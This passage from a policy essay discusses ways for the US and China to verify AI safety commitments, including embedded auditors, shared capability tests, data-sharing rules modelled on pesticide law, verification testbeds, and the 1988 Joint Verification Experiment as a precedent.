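Wider embedded assessment could start with the auditors that companies have promised to hire under the accord. The most useful addition would be to give these auditors the right to report certain dangers to the government without the company's permission. This would help American officials but give China little reason for confidence, and the United States is unlikely to admit Chinese assessors to American laboratories soon. Each government could instead run a common set of agreed tests on its own companies' models and exchange the results. Friedman favors common evaluations of specific catastrophic capabilities. A government could misreport its scores, so the exchange would do more to build a shared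 way of judging danger than to catch cheating.

Experts at rival companies could understand a new method immediately and would have a motive to point out its dangers, but also to exaggerate them. American pesticide law is one model for making sharing fairer. Since 1978, a company that relies on certain safety data from a competitor has had to offer payment, and an arbitrator sets the amount if they can't agree. AI companies could begin by sharing safety findings, or simply tell each other whether they are seriously pursuing neuralese, so that none pursues it only because it fears the others are. Antitrust law may make them cautious about going further, and sharing with Chinese competitors would meet the same resistance as Plan A's proposal to publish everything.

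Developing verification tools in advance requires the least consent. IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry that would run hardware testbeds, hold prize competitions and build a fully verifiable data center. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that would help lead the consortium, would get at least $84 million a year for all its work. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to improve the monitoring they can do without China's cooperation. None of this would force a company to reveal its current research, and the government could start without deciding whether it wants a slowdown.

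The strongest reason to begin negotiations early is that time is short. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project concedes in its own assessment that many essential systems don't exist, and that core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring hasn't started or isn't on track. Yet the scenario goes from prototypes to nearly complete accounting of the world's compute in about three years. Amodo adds that engineers need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one. A device that can show chips aren't training a model may not help show that a model has passed a safety test. Negotiators therefore have to make some decisions before the hardware is ready.

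Amodo cites the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent. American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each with their own equipment. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground tests, but it came into force only in 1990, after they agreed on better ways to check compliance. The experiment worked politically because each side could see what the other's instruments measured. Beijing would have much less reason to rely on an American testbed that Chinese engineers had never tried to defeat.
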